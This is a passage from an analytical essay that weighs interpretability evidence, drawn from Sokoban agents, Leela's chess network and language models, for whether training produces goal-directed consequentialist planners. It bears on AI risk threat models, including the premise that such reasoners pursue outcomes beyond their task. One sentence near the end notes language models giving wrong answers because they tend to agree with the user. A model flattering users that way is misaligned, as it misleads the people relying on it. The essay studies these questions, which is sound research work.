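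AI training could produce consequentialist reasoners more readily than evolution did, because developers can reward success at tasks that need planning, whereas evolution selects for reproduction, which usually doesn't need it. But evolution searched for a few billion years across a whole planet of organisms, and no developer can run a search that large.

### Networks that play Sokoban

With trained networks, researchers can repeat the search under different conditions and examine what it produced. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

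Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning. Their main design, called DRC, passes the board through three layers of memory cells three times before each move. It contains no simulator of the game and no planning procedure, but the repeated passes give it time it could use to plan. The researchers compared DRC with other general designs and with three that had some planning structure built in. I2A simulates possible futures, ATreeC's structure imitates a search tree, and VIN's imitates a standard method for calculating the value of every state.

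| Network | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep image network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain image network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Flat memory network | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

All three designs with built-in planning finished behind DRC and the two image networks, so a search can do well at a planning task without starting from a planner. The general layout of the network still mattered a lot. The flat memory network also repeats its computation, but it doesn't arrange its memory like the board, and it solved only 74% of the levels. We can't tell from this whether the flat network couldn't represent a better solution (a failure of premise 1) or training failed to find one (a failure of premise 2).

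The length of the search also mattered. On a simpler task, finding a path across a grid with obstacles, a search of a million steps did better in VIN's narrow space, which suited the task, than in DRC's more general one. VIN solved 80% of the levels and DRC only 30%. After ten million steps, DRC solved 99% and VIN 97%.

The training also rewarded partial success, with 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box pushed onto a target. Variety seems to have helped for a similar reason. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels than networks trained on more. Guez and colleagues think a larger collection works as a natural curriculum, in which success on easy levels prepares the network for harder ones. According to the argument from varied tasks, variety gives planners a higher score, but here it may also have made good solutions easier to reach.

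Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour rather than by looking for a plan inside the network, partly because they doubted that a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. To test whether extra time helped, they made the trained DRC network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while the flat memory network's didn't improve. They also tested DRC on levels with seven boxes after training it with four. Its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version.

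DRC was evidently computing something useful while it stood still, because a program that only looked up a stored move for each position would gain nothing from waiting. But repeatedly applying a set of rules of thumb might also give better results with more time. As with the two Pong players, finding out whether DRC was searching requires examining its internal computation.

### Reading a plan from the network

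Later researchers did this with the same design. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that DRC holds a plan that affects its moves. Before a push that it can't undo, the network sometimes moves in a cycle, and its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. The network seems to use the cycles as extra time to plan. But the evidence was compatible with either a search through possible plans or the gradual repair of one plan by rules of thumb.

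Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence what it does. They tested each condition separately.

To look for plans, they trained probes, which are very simple programs that each predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would push a box off that square and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given only the board, so the network was storing information about its own future moves. Put together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

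A network could store such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing it would change the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. While the agent played, they altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as never to be used. They also added a signal for the first step of the long route. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random changes of the same size, it did so in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. Intervening in the first layer had a weaker effect on boxes, which the agent pushed the long way in 56.2% of cases.

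The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network seems to start with an obvious route, detect that it is blocked, and replace it with a longer one. In others, it extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The stored plan also became more accurate when the agent had extra time. But nobody has found the step at which the network predicts the results of two plans and compares them, as a planner in the sense used here does.

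They also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate stored plans tended to gain more from extra thinking time. This suggests that planning developed gradually, as premise 2 requires.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined the mechanism in more detail. A channel in this network is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Many of DRC's channels turned out to directly represent how strongly the agent tends to move in a particular direction, either soon or later.

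DRC is unusually well suited to planning because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory, and the repeated passes let the network extend a route from one square to the next. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. These findings support the literal convergence claim. However, the plans they found cover only what happens on the board, so they don't test premise 5, that a reasoner found by search pursues outcomes outside its task.

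### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the external search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network has 15 layers and no loops, so it must choose each move in a fixed number of steps.

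Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. These puzzles are hard to solve by simple rules, since the right first move often looks bad until one sees what follows. They then tested whether the network represented the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply. A probe identified this second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained network.

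They also made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the network while it processed the original position. This had an unusually large effect when the later move would end on that square. In one middle layer, it reduced the probability of the right first move from, say, 50% to 13%. The network was therefore using information about the later move to choose the first one.

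Arbital suggested that a three-layer network without loops could probably never become an optimizer in its own right. The network in the chess engine Leela also has no loops, but it looks ahead, so a fixed number of steps limits how far a network can plan without ruling out planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

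Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play and couldn't say whether the network compared alternatives. Cruz found evidence that the network considers several, which brings it closer to a planner in the strict sense.

However, the network learned by imitating moves that an earlier version of Leela had chosen with its external search, so it didn't discover look-ahead from wins and losses alone. The Sokoban results are better evidence for the convergence claim in this respect, because those networks learned from reward. Jenner and colleagues also point out that chess may favour looking ahead more than most tasks do.

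### When habit wins

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same chess network sometimes works out the right move and then plays another. They applied the network's final step, which turns internal activity into a choice of move, to each earlier layer to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, this gave the winning move at a middle layer, but the last layers replaced it. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

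A later study repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 chess puzzles that the network got wrong. Look-ahead seemed to be working normally. The network still represented the later moves, and they still affected the probability of the correct first move. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. A separate part of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of cases it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

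The winning line in 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved sacrificing a piece, but the network usually played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety in the last layers. To test this, they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to threats from the opponent. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously failed but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference is sometimes useful.

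Training rewarded the network for matching the external search, not for playing safely as such. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. The positions probably never came up in training, so the network relied on a pattern that works in ordinary games.

This fits poorly with premise 3. Planning should be most valuable in unfamiliar positions, because stored rules don't cover them, but here the planning succeeded in such positions and the stored rule overrode it. We shouldn't make too much of this, since the network solves 88.6% of the general set and forgotten puzzles make up only a small part of the rest of its play. Still, finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

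A defender of the convergence claim could answer that stronger optimization would remove the habit. If these positions had come up in training, it would have corrected the network on nearly all of them. The defender could add that the complete program finds the right moves once its external search has enough time. Both points are fair, but every trained system will meet some positions missing from its training, and the external search is a planner that people built.

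### Models of the world

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough long goals must have a model of its world. Their theorem doesn't depend on how the agent came to exist, so it would apply to any sufficiently competent agent that a search produces.

A theorem about behaviour alone can't show whether information about the future influenced a network's choice of action, since it holds even for the walled grid's tables. Bush and colleagues had to intervene in their Sokoban network, and Jenner and colleagues in their chess network, to find that out.

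A world model isn't a goal either. In the theorem, the agent receives its goals from outside, one at a time, and it needs the same model for all of them. A model of Sokoban would be just as useful to a player who wanted to push every box into a corner as to one who wanted to solve the puzzle. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does when nobody gives it a goal.

### Language models

Language models are a poor test of the convergence claim, even though they are the most capable products of large-scale search so far. Developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people. That text is full of recipes, battle plans and proofs, so a model that predicts it well has to learn something about how people plan. Developers then train the model further by rewarding success at tasks. If the finished model plans, it may have learned to do so from the rewards, or it may have copied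 the planning in the text. Leela's network has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it imitated a program that was already searching.

Researchers have found some signs of planning. Jenner and colleagues mention work from 2023 showing that a model's internal activity partway through a text already contains some information about words beyond the next one. But that work didn't focus on whether this information influences the next word. It may be a by-product, just as someone who says "once upon" already has "a time" in mind without having planned anything.

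Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, it sometimes goes back and corrects a mistake, much as the Sokoban network replaces a blocked route. A model that writes out its reasoning has an advantage over Leela's network because, although each pass through the model has a fixed number of steps, later passes can build on the text already written. The model can therefore work through one option, then another, and compare them.

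Sandmann and colleagues describe this kind of training as a search over possible chains of reasoning. The model proposes chains, and training reinforces the ones that reach a correct answer. If planning within a chain leads to more correct answers, training should make planning more common, even if the model first learned it from people. That would be some evidence for premise 3, that reasoners outscore their rivals, but very little for premise 2, because most of the search had already been done by learning from human text.

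A cleaner test would compare four models, varying whether the training text includes human examples of planning and whether the model is also trained on tasks. If the model trained on tasks without those examples planned, we could attribute the planning to the search. The Sokoban networks come closest to this condition, but in a much simpler world.

There is also evidence that neural networks use rules of thumb where one might expect a general method. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 result that networks can do arithmetic with many rough rules instead of a procedure that works for all numbers. They also cite cases in which a language model seems to have the right answer in its middle layers, then gives a wrong one because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user.

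Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, raised a related objection in 2026. He argued that trained models don't pursue a single goal in a clean, consequentialist way. The two parts of this objection bear on different premises. The convergence claim doesn't require a single goal. A person can want a career, a family and a quiet weekend, and still plan for each of them, and a model with many conflicting aims could do the same. If Amodei is right that models don't have a single goal, this mainly affects premise 5 and MIRI's picture of a reasoner that directs everything towards one outcome.

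The chess results fit the other part of the claim, that the pursuit of goals isn't clean. Leela's network learned from a single kind of target in a game with clear rules, and it still learned a mixture of look-ahead and habit. A language model learns from far more varied material and has many more habits to acquire, so its behaviour is unlikely to be tidier.

But an untidy planner can still be capable. The chess network plays very well even though it favours safe moves, and its habits hurt it only in certain positions. Much therefore depends on whether further training removes such habits. In the forgotten puzzles, the training target clearly favoured the planned move, so enough training on similar positions should weaken the habit there. Many tasks people give language models have no such target, and when nobody can say which answer is correct, it is not obvious why training would favour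 the planned answer over the habitual one.
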